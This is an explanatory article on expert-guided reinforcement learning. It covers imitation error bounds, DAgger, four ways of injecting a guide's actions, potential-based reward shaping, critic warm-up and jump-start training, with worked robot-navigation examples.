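# Expert-guided reinforcement learning: starting well, tuning the guidance, and coping with a poor guide

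## What is expert-guided reinforcement learning?

Expert-guided reinforcement learning trains a machine to make a sequence of decisions when a working but imperfect way of making them already exists. The machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but during training it can also request an action from an existing decision-maker. This may be a hand-tuned controller, a route planner, a policy left over from earlier training, or a person. Papers call it an expert, a teacher or an oracle, but "guide" (written π_g) is a safer term because the decision-maker need not act optimally. The policy being trained is the learner (π), which should eventually act alone and, with luck, better than the guide.

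*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) defines the setting by the learner's ability to query the guide at any state it visits during training.

### The basic terms

A wheeled robot must cross a cluttered room to reach a goal on the far side. At each time step the robot is in some state s, here its position, its heading and the furniture around it. It picks an action a, such as a pair of wheel speeds. The action leads to a new state and a reward r, a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. One attempt at the crossing is an episode, and its length in steps, T, is the horizon.

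The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. That small difference is the robot's only incentive to take the shorter route. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

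The robot finds out its return only when the episode ends, so it discovers late that a left turn at step 3 was a mistake. Many methods therefore train a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The critic can learn from each step, as training moves its estimate towards r + γ·Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. In actor-critic learning, a separate component, the actor, holds the policy, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated returns.

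Methods also differ in whose actions they can learn from. On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), need actions that the current policy chose, so they collect fresh experience after each update. Off-policy methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions that any policy chose, including human demonstrations. An off-policy learner can therefore add the guide's actions to its stored experience as they are, while an on-policy learner has to account for the guide having chosen them. On-policy methods remain popular anyway. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that a single graphics processor can now run thousands of simulated environments in parallel, which makes fresh experience quick to collect. Off-policy methods need fewer steps but use more computation on each.

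### Why learning from scratch begins badly

An untrained robot has an arbitrary policy and an uninformed critic, so it has to explore. The simplest method is ε-greedy, in which the robot takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the critic's highest-valued action. When the reward is sparse, as it is here, the robot has no evidence that any action is better than another until it reaches the goal by chance.

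*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) restates a 1993 result that on some tasks, ε-greedy exploration starting from a critic that rates everything zero needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon before its policy comes within 0.5 of the best achievable return. The task used in the proof works like a combination lock. For the robot, an equivalent would be a corridor with 20 junctions, each with two exits, where every wrong exit leads back to the start. Random choices would get through about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). This is a worst case, and exploration methods that seek out uncertain states avoid it in theory, but they need good estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from large neural networks working on camera images. A guide that gets through the corridor, even clumsily, makes the search far shorter.

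Random exploration can also cause damage. Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, mention a robot that damages itself by falling repeatedly as it learns to walk, and a cooling controller that lets a server room overheat while it experiments. They also give an example where random exploration is hopeless but harmless, the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives rewards only after long, specific series of actions. Training in a simulator avoids physical damage, but the policy eventually has to run on the real machine.

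### Why copying the guide is not enough

If a guide can already cross the room, the obvious shortcut is to copy it. Behaviour cloning does this with supervised learning. It records the guide's crossings as pairs of state and action, then trains a network to predict the action from the state. It needs no reward or exploration, but it has two weaknesses, the better known of which is that errors compound.

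The classic analysis is in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who build on earlier work by two of them. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, ignore discounting, and let ε now stand for the probability that the copy disagrees with the guide, averaged over the states that the guide visits. Over T steps the chance of at least one slip is at most Tε. After a slip the robot may be somewhere the guide never went, wedged against a chair for instance, with no data on what to do there. In the worst case it earns nothing for the rest of the episode, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives

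J(π) ≥ J(π_g) − T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the copy may lose 10 of a possible 100. If the episode is twice as long, it may lose 40 of 200. The bound is tight, meaning that the copy does lose this much on some tasks.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the guide's advice on the states the learner reaches. In the first round, the guide controls the robot and the learner trains on the resulting data. In each later round, the learner controls the robot, the guide supplies the action it would have taken at every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The guide may also control the robot part of the time in early rounds, as long as its share shrinks towards zero. If the robot tends to wedge itself against chairs, the data will soon include advice on getting away from them.

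A different argument now applies. Let ε be the rate of disagreement on the states that the learner itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the guide drives from then on. Compare a run in which the learner drives for t steps and the guide finishes with a run in which the learner drives for t + 1 steps. The two policies differ at a single step, and the difference costs at most u times the chance of disagreement there. Adding up T such comparisons leads from a run driven wholly by the guide to one driven wholly by the learner:

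J(π) ≥ J(π_g) − uTε.

DAgger's guarantee has this form, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The loss now grows linearly with the length of the episode if u stays small, meaning that the guide can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If the room has an open stairwell, u can be as large as T, and DAgger then loses this advantage.

Experiments in the same paper show the mechanism. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game on a track that floats in space, a linear controller learned from a human how to steer using the game image. More laps of human driving did not make the cloned controller fall off less often, because the laps were all alike and none contained a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of data per round, the controller never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the guide was a near-optimal planner with access to the game's internal state,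 which the learner could not see. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from well back, so its data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

Introductions to the subject still usually contrast quadratic and linear error, as in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), but some theoretical results complicate that contrast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic error, even one that actively queries the guide. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid it if the guide is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps, and the learner's class of policies contains the guide's. Under these assumptions, the error grows linearly with the horizon when rewards arrive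 at every step. It does not grow with the horizon when the total reward has a fixed cap, as with the robot's single point for arriving. Querying the guide brings no improvement in general under the same assumptions.

The conditions often don't hold for a robot, because an action such as setting a wheel speed is continuous and no copy matches it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Demonstrations that cover a wide spread of states avoid the problem, and so can more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that committing to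 k actions at a time reduces the growth over T steps from 2^T to about (k+1)^(T/k), which is still exponential. For 16 steps in chunks of four, that is 625 instead of 65,536.

Guides also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a guide that follows a good policy but with probability η takes its action from a noise distribution instead. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of recorded demonstrations needed to learn the good policy grows exponentially with the horizon T. If the learner can query the guide on the states it reaches itself, a polynomial number of queries is enough. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, studied a faultless guide and measured the effort of giving advice per state instead of per episode. They proved that querying beats cloning when mistakes are easy to repair and a query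 takes not much more effort than a recorded step. On several of four simulated locomotion tasks, querying matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states.

"Quadratic for cloning, linear for DAgger" is a fair summary of the 2010 bounds, but it doesn't reliably predict how the two methods compare on a particular task. For the guides considered here, which make mistakes and output continuous actions, the case for querying them in the states the learner visits looks strong.

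The second weakness of copying, which DAgger shares, is that the learner has no reason to do better than the guide. If the guide always goes the long way round the table, a perfect copy does too, and its training counts the shorter path as an error. As Affinita and colleagues put it, the copy "inherits the expert's ceiling". Learning from reward removes that ceiling. In the method that Berthelot and colleagues propose, the learner stores the action taken, the reward that followed and the next state, and it never treats the guide's choice as the right answer. A robot that takes the shorter path and arrives two steps sooner gets a higher return, and the critic can learn this.

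### What the guides are, and where they can help

Most real guides come from control engineering. Berthelot and colleagues list PID controllers, which correct an error in proportion to its size, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. They also list model-predictive controllers, which use a model of the system to plan a short way ahead, motion planners, rhythmic pattern generators for walking, and cloned policies. Engineers usually tune such controllers on an idealised model that does not quite match the machine, which is one reason they are rarely optimal. The shortfall varies between tasks. In two industrial tasks that Berthelot and colleagues simulated, the controller earned 98% and 80% of the return that reinforcement learning reached without a guide. Other guides are rules of thumb, policies trained earlier or for a related task, and people.

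A guide that the learner can query differs from a file of demonstrations, which covers only the states somebody visited while recording. Daoudi and colleagues note that for dangerous systems such a file leaves out the most important region, since nobody can collect data close to a catastrophe. A controller can compute an action for the edge of the stairwell even if nobody has driven there, though the action may be poor. Guides also differ in how many queries they can answer. A PID controller can supply millions of actions with very little computation, while a person tires. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the human attention needed. The robot can ask for help only in states that are unfamiliar or where it is likely to fail, or the person can watch and take control when the robot struggles.

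A guide can be global, giving useful actions across the whole state space, or local, giving them only in part of it. A confidence function c(s), between 0 and 1, indicates where a local guide is useful. For example, the robot might have a reliable routine for getting through a doorway but none for the rest of the room. Daoudi and colleagues, who introduced this formulation, argue that local guides are the realistic case for complex systems. Industrial controllers often work well only near a chosen operating point, and emergency routines only near danger. The researchers do not assume that a guide is optimal even inside its own region, or that any combination of local guides can solve the task, so the agent has to learn the rest from reward.

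### Four tests for a method

Daoudi and colleagues also compared ways of using a guide by four criteria, which apply just as well to global guides. The first is a good start, meaning that the agent acts sensibly from the earliest episodes, before the learner has learned anything. The second is ease of tuning. Most methods have a parameter that sets how much the guide counts, and a method that works only at one value, different for every task, is of little use on a machine where each trial is expensive. The third is recovery from a bad guide, which means the learner still reaches a good policy when the advice is poor or misleading. The fourth is safety, which means the agent keeps out of catastrophic states during and after training.

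These demands conflict. An agent that always obeys the guide starts well, and is safe if the guide is safe, but it can't recover where the guide is wrong. Daoudi and colleagues scored four methods and only their own passed every test, which is a good reason to look at what other groups found.

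## At which points can a guide's actions enter learning?

An actor-critic agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a reward, updates its critic and then updates its policy. A guide can intervene at any of these steps, and the choice of step largely determines how well a method does on the four tests. Daoudi and colleagues formalised four designs. Strict action guidance sends the guide's action straight to the machine, while perturbed action guidance first adds a learned correction to it. Reward guidance changes the reward, and policy-improvement guidance changes the policy update.

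In the formulas, a_g(s) is the guide's action in state s, and c(s) is the guide's confidence there. The squared distance between the learner's action π(s) and the guide's is D(s) = ‖π(s) − a_g(s)‖². Daoudi and colleagues assume that the guide always gives the same action in the same state, since engineers rarely install randomised controllers, whose unusual actions might damage the machine.

### Letting the guide act where it is confident

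Under strict action guidance, the agent's action is

a = a_g(s) if c(s) ≥ c_min, and a = π(s) otherwise,

where the engineer chooses the threshold c_min. The robot's doorway routine, for example, would drive in the doorway and the learner everywhere else. The robot can get through the door in its first episode, and there is little to tune. The price is that training never improves the robot's behaviour in the doorway. If the routine creeps through at half speed, the finished robot does too. The design suits guides that are optimal, or good enough for the job, in the region where they act.

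Sharing control in this way creates a problem for the critic. Its training target is r + γ·Q(s′, a′), and something has to supply the next action a′. Suppose s is the last state before the doorway and s′ is the first state inside it. The guide always acts at s′, so the stored experience contains only the guide's actions there. If the learner supplies a′, the target depends on the value of an action the robot has never tried in that state. The network might estimate that value as 1.5, although no return in this task can exceed 1. With γ = 0.99, the critic then learns a value of about 1.49 for the step before the doorway and 1.47 for the step before that. In ordinary training, the agent would soon try the overrated action, get a poor return and correct the estimate. Here the guide has control at s′, so the agent never tries the action and the estimate is not corrected.

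The remedy is to take a′ from the combined policy that drives the robot, so a′ = a_g(s′) where c(s′) ≥ c_min and a′ = π(s′) elsewhere. The critic then estimates the return of that combined policy. Daoudi and colleagues compared the two targets for strict action guidance and got better results with the combined policy in every environment they tested. The remedy requires an algorithm that evaluates a given policy. An algorithm that builds its target from the highest-valued action, as Q-learning does, can't use the guide's choice in that target.

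A critic trained this way still has little data on what would happen if the learner drove through the doorway. Berthelot and colleagues found a related fault in imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), a 2024 method in which the critic rates the guide's action and the learner's, and the agent executes the higher-rated one. In states where the guide's action keeps getting the higher rating, only the guide's actions enter the stored experience, while the actor keeps shifting towards actions for which the critic has no fresh data. Berthelot and colleagues call this the critic blind spot, and on one task it left IBRL performing slightly worse than an agent with no guide. Most of the shortfall came from IBRL's use of the guide's action in the critic's target.

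That finding seems to conflict with the advice to train on the combined policy, probably because the two cases have different aims. The critic needs the guide's action in its target if the guide will always act, but if the learner should eventually take over, it also needs experience of the learner's own actions in the same states.

### Rewarding agreement with the guide

Reward guidance leaves the learner in control and changes what it earns:

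r̃ = r − β·c(s)·D(s).

The guidance weight β usually shrinks over training on a schedule the engineer writes by hand. Because the critic learns from r̃, the guide also influences earlier choices. The critic can learn that a route leads to a lot of disagreement later, and the learner can avoid that route from the start.

The best policy for r̃ may not be the best policy for r. Suppose the guide takes 17 steps to go round the table and another route takes 15. With γ = 0.99, the short route has a discounted return of 0.860 and the long one 0.843. Suppose the short route also requires the robot to differ from the guide by 0.5 on each of its first five steps, in a region where c(s) = 1. Each of those steps incurs a penalty of 0.25β, for a discounted total of about 1.23β. Any β above 0.014 therefore makes the long route the better choice under r̃. The factor c(s) adds a second distortion because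 it applies the penalty only where the guide is confident, so the robot can avoid the penalty by staying out of the places where the guide could help most.

Positive bonuses can cause worse failures. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which the designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

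### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. It starts with a score V(s) for every state, known as a potential, and pays the agent for changes in the score:

r + γ·V(s′) − V(s).

The proof adds up the extra payments over an episode of T steps. The payment at step t contains +γ^(t+1)·V(s_{t+1}), and the payment at the next step contains the same quantity with a minus sign. Everything between the two ends cancels:

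Σ γ^t·[γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] = γ^T·V(s_T) − V(s_0), for t from 0 to T − 1.

If V is zero wherever an episode can end, only −V(s_0) remains. In a task that never ends, the term γ^T·V(s_T) shrinks to nothing as long as V is bounded and γ is below 1. The agent has no influence over its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone. The same sum, started from state s with first action a, gives

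Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The difference does not depend on a, so the best action in each state stays the best. The identity holds for any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. In Klassen's miniature, scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the path add 3 for each step forward and subtract 3 for each step back. A round trip therefore still reduces the total reward by 2, as it did without the bonuses.

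V must be zero in final states, a condition that is easy to overlook. If the robot can end an episode by crashing in a state where V = 0.9, it keeps an extra reward of 0.9·γ^T that it might not get by ending elsewhere. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that designers who learn V from data have to set it to zero in final states explicitly, because learning does not guarantee it.

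The ideal score would be the best achievable return from each state. Optimal actions would then have a shaped value of zero and all others a negative value, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Designers have to use estimates instead. In one of the original experiments, on a grid where 80% of moves went the intended way, the score was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

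A guide that supplies actions does not directly supply such a score. An engineer could run the guide from many states and use its average return as V, but that takes extra experience and yields a poor score if the guide is poor. The agreement bonus in reward guidance depends on the action as well as the state, so the proof does not cover it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when the score V(s, a) depends on both, the shaped value becomes Q(s, a) − V(s, a). This can change the order of the actions, so the agent has to add V(s, a) back before it chooses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 technique for converting any bonus into this form. Later researchers showed that the conversion can still change the optimal policy and proposed fading the bonus to zero by the end of training. According to Bahrpeyma,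 the 2025 method instead uses the critic's own estimates to adjust the bonus, so that actions that are worse for the original task stay worse. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

Safe shaping does not always help. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a reinforcement learner with a suitable starting critic behaves like one that receives the shaping rewards. For Q-learning with a table of values, this means starting each entry at V(s) instead of zero. Such shaping is therefore a first guess at the answer, and its benefit depends on what it replaces. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the benefit depends on the critic's initial values and on the task's own rewards. Adding the same constant to every score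 should not change the ranking of policies, but Bahrpeyma reports that in their experiments with deep networks it measurably improved the results.

Daoudi and colleagues tried reward guidance on three tasks, got poor results and did not pursue it. They tested only a plain agreement bonus, so potential-based shaping remains untested in their setting.

### Adding imitation to the policy update

Policy-improvement guidance leaves the reward and the critic's target alone. When the actor updates, it maximises

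E[Q(s, π(s)) − β·c(s)·D(s)],

where the average runs over stored states. The first part favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second is the imitation term. Unlike reward guidance, this objective counts disagreement only in the states of the current batch. It ignores any disagreement that an action may lead to later.

Some early versions of the idea used recorded demonstrations instead of a guide that the learner can query. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), published in 2018, kept demonstrations in the same store of experience as the agent's own attempts. It also added what Affinita and colleagues describe as a large-margin loss, which pushes the demonstrated action's value above that of every other action by a set margin. Another 2018 method imitated a demonstration only where the critic rated the demonstrated action higher. Daoudi and colleagues trace the version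 with a queryable guide to a third 2018 paper, on "kickstarting" a new agent from a trained one. Successors to kickstarting either keep β constant or reduce it slowly.

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, combine features of the reward and policy-update designs. Their objective sums r_t − β·H_t over the episode, where H_t measures disagreement with the guide. They note that the imitation part can count as reward shaping. But they train one critic on the task reward and another on agreement, then combine the two with weight β when the actor updates. They can therefore change β at any time without retraining either critic, whereas under plain reward guidance, changing β makes the critic's existing estimates outdated.

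The measure of disagreement between guide and learner also matters. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026), the guide is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Such models are slow and imprecise, so the learner queries the guide only a few times in each batch of experience. The imitation term penalises the angle between the two movements, regardless of their size. If the guide's movement is 0.1 to the right and the learner's is 0.4 to the right, the squared distance is 0.09 but the angular penalty is zero. The learner can therefore copy the guide's direction and learn the speed from reward. Once the reward is rising reliably, training continues without the guide.

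None of these versions controls the machine directly. The imitation term affects the learner's behaviour only after some updates, so an untrained learner takes its first actions without help.

### Why a penalty does not keep the learner close

Daoudi and colleagues derive policy-improvement guidance from a stricter problem, which is to maximise E[Q(s, π(s))] subject to

E[c(s)·D(s)] ≤ d,

where d is the average disagreement that the engineer will accept. With a small d at first and a larger one later, the learner would start near the guide and explore outwards. Solving this exactly is difficult with neural networks, so practitioners subtract β times the disagreement from the objective instead. In doing so they lose the limit d.

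A single state is enough to show the effect. Suppose actions are numbers, the guide chooses 0 with full confidence, and the critic's estimate is a straight line, Q = k·a. The learner maximises k·a − β·a², so it chooses a = k/(2β). With β = 1 and a slope of k = 0.2, the learner stays within 0.1 of the guide. If the slope rises to 1, the same β lets it move 0.5 away, and holding it to 0.1 would take β = 5. Nobody knows in advance how steep the critic's estimate will become. Early in training its slopes are mostly wrong, so a spurious one can pull the learner away from the guide when the learner has the least experience of other actions.

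In some problems no value of β works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task is to minimise cos x + β·sin x, a curve that bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. For β below 1 that point is x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For β above 1 it is x = 0, which is within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. The example is artificial, but such failures are possible when a problem is non-convex, as training a neural network is.

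Ramirez and colleagues recommend keeping the limit as a constraint and letting the weight adapt. The weight rises while the learner exceeds the limit and falls while the learner is within it. With enough damping, this rule finds the right answer in their example. If the weight starts at zero, as it usually does, it begins to rise only after the learner has crossed the limit, which is too late if a single crossing could mean a fall down a stairwell.

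Even an exact solution could let the learner differ substantially from the guide in individual states, because the constraint applies to an average. Suppose d = 0.01 and there are 100 stored states, all with full confidence. The learner could copy the guide perfectly in 99 of them and differ by a whole unit in the last.

### Correcting the guide within a bound

Perturbed action guidance puts a limit on each action. The agent's action is

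a = a_g(s) + w·ξ(s, a_g(s)) if c(s) ≥ c_min, and a = π(s) otherwise.

Here ξ is a learned correction between −Φ and Φ, and w is a scheduled value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts ξ to maximise E[c(s)·Q(s, a_g(s) + ξ)], using a critic trained on the combined policy, including the corrections. When w = 0, the agent acts exactly as the guide would within the guide's region. Daoudi and colleagues raised w gradually from 0 in their safety tasks. In their other tasks they kept it at 1 throughout, so an untrained correction disturbed the guide's actions from the first step.

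Suppose that wheel speeds run from −1 to 1, the guide chooses 0.8 and Φ is 0.5. The agent can then reach speeds from 0.3 to 1.0, since the correction could add up to 0.5 but the wheel cannot exceed 1. It can learn the best speed if that is 0.6, but not if it is −0.2, however long it trains, because reaching −0.2 would take a Φ of at least 1. Even Φ = 1.5, which Daoudi and colleagues describe as covering the whole action space, would leave speeds below −0.7 out of reach in this example.

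Berthelot and colleagues observed this limit in a similar method that adds a bounded correction to the guide's action everywhere. With a nearly optimal guide, the correction stayed close to zero and the agent matched the guide from the first evaluation. With a weak guide, the agent needed a larger correction than the bound allowed, and more training did not help. They attribute both the quick start and the limited final performance to the bound.

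Φ also limits only the actions, not the states they lead to. If the robot repeats a correction of 0.5 for ten steps, it can end up far from the guide's path, possibly in states where the guide itself performs badly. Discrete actions, such as pressing buttons on a game controller, can't be adjusted slightly. For those, Daoudi and colleagues suggest letting the guide act with a probability that shrinks over training and the learner act the rest of the time. This removes the bound, because the learner may choose any action on its turns.

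Both designs that act through the guide still need it after training, which is a problem if the guide is a person or relies on information available only in the simulator.

### How the designers scored their designs

Daoudi and colleagues summarised the four designs in a table of ticks and crosses:

| Design | Good start | Ease of tuning | Recovery from a bad guide | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
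| Strict action guidance | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Reward guidance | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Policy-improvement guidance | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Perturbed action guidance | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The last row is the group's own method, so the entries are claims that need checking against other evidence. They are based on six simulated tasks with five runs per agent, and on only three of those tasks for reward guidance. The table gives policy-improvement guidance a cross for a good start, but the group reports that in the three tasks where the guide was meant to speed up learning, every guided agent it compared started better than the unguided one. The safety tick for strict action guidance is valid only if the guide is safe.

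The row with four ticks is the hardest to accept without qualification, because perturbed action guidance can recover from a bad guide only if Φ is at least as large as the guide's error, but its safety depends on keeping Φ small.

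## How does a guide get an untrained agent started?

With actor-critic methods, copying a good guide into the actor and improving the copy with reinforcement learning usually fails to avoid the bad early phase of training. Uchendu and colleagues trained an agent to a medium level, kept its actor, replaced its critic with an untrained one and resumed training. The agent's returns fell, and it lost the skill it had started with.

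Suppose the copied actor correctly sets a wheel speed of 0.6 in some state. An untrained critic outputs arbitrary numbers, perhaps 0.02 for a speed of 0.6 and 0.05 for −0.4. The actor's update depends only on differences between these estimates, so it shifts the speed towards −0.4 even though the difference is meaningless. The robot then performs worse and gathers new experience with this worse policy. By the time the critic's estimates become accurate, little of the copied behaviour remains.

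The guide can't supply the missing critic directly, because it outputs actions and not values. Its experience helps only partly. If the guide always takes the same exit at a junction, its data can be used to estimate the value of that exit but not the other. Uchendu and colleagues note that a critic needs both good and bad data to start well. *S3AC* (2026), which is about training language models to reason, offers some support. A critic pre-trained on attempts by policies of different strengths led to faster learning than one pre-trained only on the starting policy's attempts, although the two critics were also trained on different amounts of data.

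### Warming up the critic

A common remedy is to warm up the critic by running the copied policy unchanged for a while and training the critic on the results before it has much influence on the actor. The actor's first updates then use estimates that are roughly right for the states the policy visits.

Even a pre-trained critic may need warm-up data collected by the guide. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pre-trained an actor and a critic on recorded data, then continued training on new experience only. Some pre-training methods give low values to actions that are missing from the recorded data. When new experience arrived, those low values entered the critic's targets and lowered its other estimates. On a simulated kitchen task, two of the three methods fell to almost no successes and never recovered.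 The group fixed this by letting the frozen pre-trained policy act for the first 5,000 steps and training on the results. Performance still dipped, but it recovered quickly. On a real robot arm that had to insert a block into a frame, success rose from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting the warm-up data.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, cloned the actor from recorded data but created a new critic instead of using a pre-trained one. They then trained the two together on the same data for 10,000 steps, which took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. On a simulated puzzle for a robot arm, this raised one algorithm's final success rate from under 0.4 to about 0.7. On three tasks with human demonstrations, it mostly made no difference. In the experiments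 of Zhou and colleagues, keeping the pre-trained critic helped most in mazes, where the recorded data covered a wide range of states. A pre-trained critic is probably worth keeping when the data is that broad, and otherwise a new one takes little time to train.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, studied agents that add a small learned correction to a frozen guide's action. When they stored 20,000 of the guide's own steps before training began, the critic's estimates stayed accurate. Without any such data, the agent never learned the hardest task, inserting a peg. Another form of warm-up, training the critic alone for a while before the correction could change, did not help and often did harm.

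The harm came from the bonus for randomness, −α·log π(a|s), that soft actor-critic adds to the critic's target at each step. Designers start the correction close to zero and with almost no randomness, so that the agent's actions stay close to the guide's, but the low randomness turns the bonus into a large penalty. Suppose an arm has seven controls, the correction has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, α is 0.01, and the agent can earn a total reward of at most 1. The penalty averages about 0.22 per step and, with γ = 0.99, can add up to 22, so the critic learns mainly about the penalty.

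Critic-only training can work in other settings. In *EVPO* (2026), 200 steps of it improved a language model's training on two grid puzzles, but that was with PPO, whose critic target normally contains no such bonus. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a randomly initialised critic made a language-model agent collapse at once. Starting the critic's output at a constant 0.1 was enough to prevent this, because a constant critic has no spurious differences for the actor to follow.

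### Letting the guide play the opening steps

Warm-up improves the critic, but it then lets the whole policy change at once. Uchendu and colleagues proposed jump-start reinforcement learning, which hands the episode to the learner piece by piece, starting from the end. The guide acts for the first h steps, called the roll-in, and the learner acts for the rest.

Suppose the guide takes 100 steps on average to cross the room, and the designer chooses ten stages. Training then runs as follows:

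1. Set h to 90. In each episode the guide drives for 90 steps, which usually brings the robot close to the goal, and the learner drives from there.
2. Store the whole episode, including the guide's part, and use it to update the learner and its critic.
3. At regular intervals, measure the return of the combined policy. Uchendu and colleagues did this every 10,000 steps in their maze tasks and averaged the last five measurements.
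4. If the average is within a set tolerance of the best earlier average, lower h by 10. Otherwise stay at this stage.
5. Continue until h is 0 and the learner drives the whole way.

The learner's early mistakes now affect only the last few steps, where the reward is near and the critic soon gets evidence about each action. When h drops to 80, the learner must cover ten new steps before reaching states it can already handle. The critic trains on both the guide's successes and the learner's errors, a mixture that a copied policy alone doesn't provide. Unlike strict or perturbed action guidance, the method does not need the guide after training.

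In a variant, the agent draws h at random from the same list of values for each episode and needs no performance measurements or tolerance.

### Why working backwards saves exploration

A roll-in can help greatly in the corridor with 20 junctions, where random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. If the robot has just 20 moves, one wrong exit ruins the attempt, so a guide that picks the right exit 90% of the time gets through the whole corridor in only 12% of its attempts.

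In the first stage, the guide plays 19 moves and reaches the last junction with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The learner then guesses between two exits, so it finds the reward after about 15 attempts on average. In the next stage, the guide plays 18 moves and the learner guesses at junction 19, but it already knows the correct exit at junction 20. If one success is enough to learn an exit, all 20 stages together take about 130 attempts.

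A guide can help even if some of its actions are wrong. A guide that takes 19 correct exits and then always the wrong one never earns any reward, but it is ideal for getting the learner started because it brings the learner to every junction. About 40 attempts are then enough.

Uchendu and colleagues express this with a coverage constant. Let d*_h(s) be the probability that an optimal policy is in state s at step h, and let d^g_h(s) be the same probability for the guide. C is the smallest number for which

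d*_h(s) ≤ C·d^g_h(s) for every state s and step h.

C is 1/0.9¹⁹, or about 7.4, for the 90% guide and 1 for the guide that always fails at the last exit. The second guide would not meet a stricter condition, common in the theory of learning from recorded data, that requires the guide to cover the optimal actions too.

The theorem covers a simplified version of the method, in which the learner trains on one step at a time. At stage h, the guide takes the first h steps, the learner chooses the next action, and the fixed policy from earlier stages finishes the episode. Each stage is therefore a single choice, rewarded by the return from that step onward.

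Let H be the horizon, π the finished policy and π* an optimal one. Compare a run in which π* acts for h steps and π finishes with a run in which π* acts for h + 1 steps. The two differ in a single action. Adding up all H comparisons, as in the argument for DAgger, gives

J(π*) − J(π) = Σ_h E[Q_h(s, π*(s)) − Q_h(s, π(s))], with s drawn from d*_h.

Here Q_h(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s at step h and letting π finish. Write g_h(s) for the gap between the best available Q_h in state s and the value of the learner's choice. Each term in the sum is at most the average of g_h over the states that the optimal policy visits. Since g_h is never negative, the definition of C makes that average at most C times the average over the states that the guide visits. Those are the states in which the learner practised at stage h, so simple exploration is enough to make the second average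 small. Calling it δ_h,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C·Σ_h δ_h.

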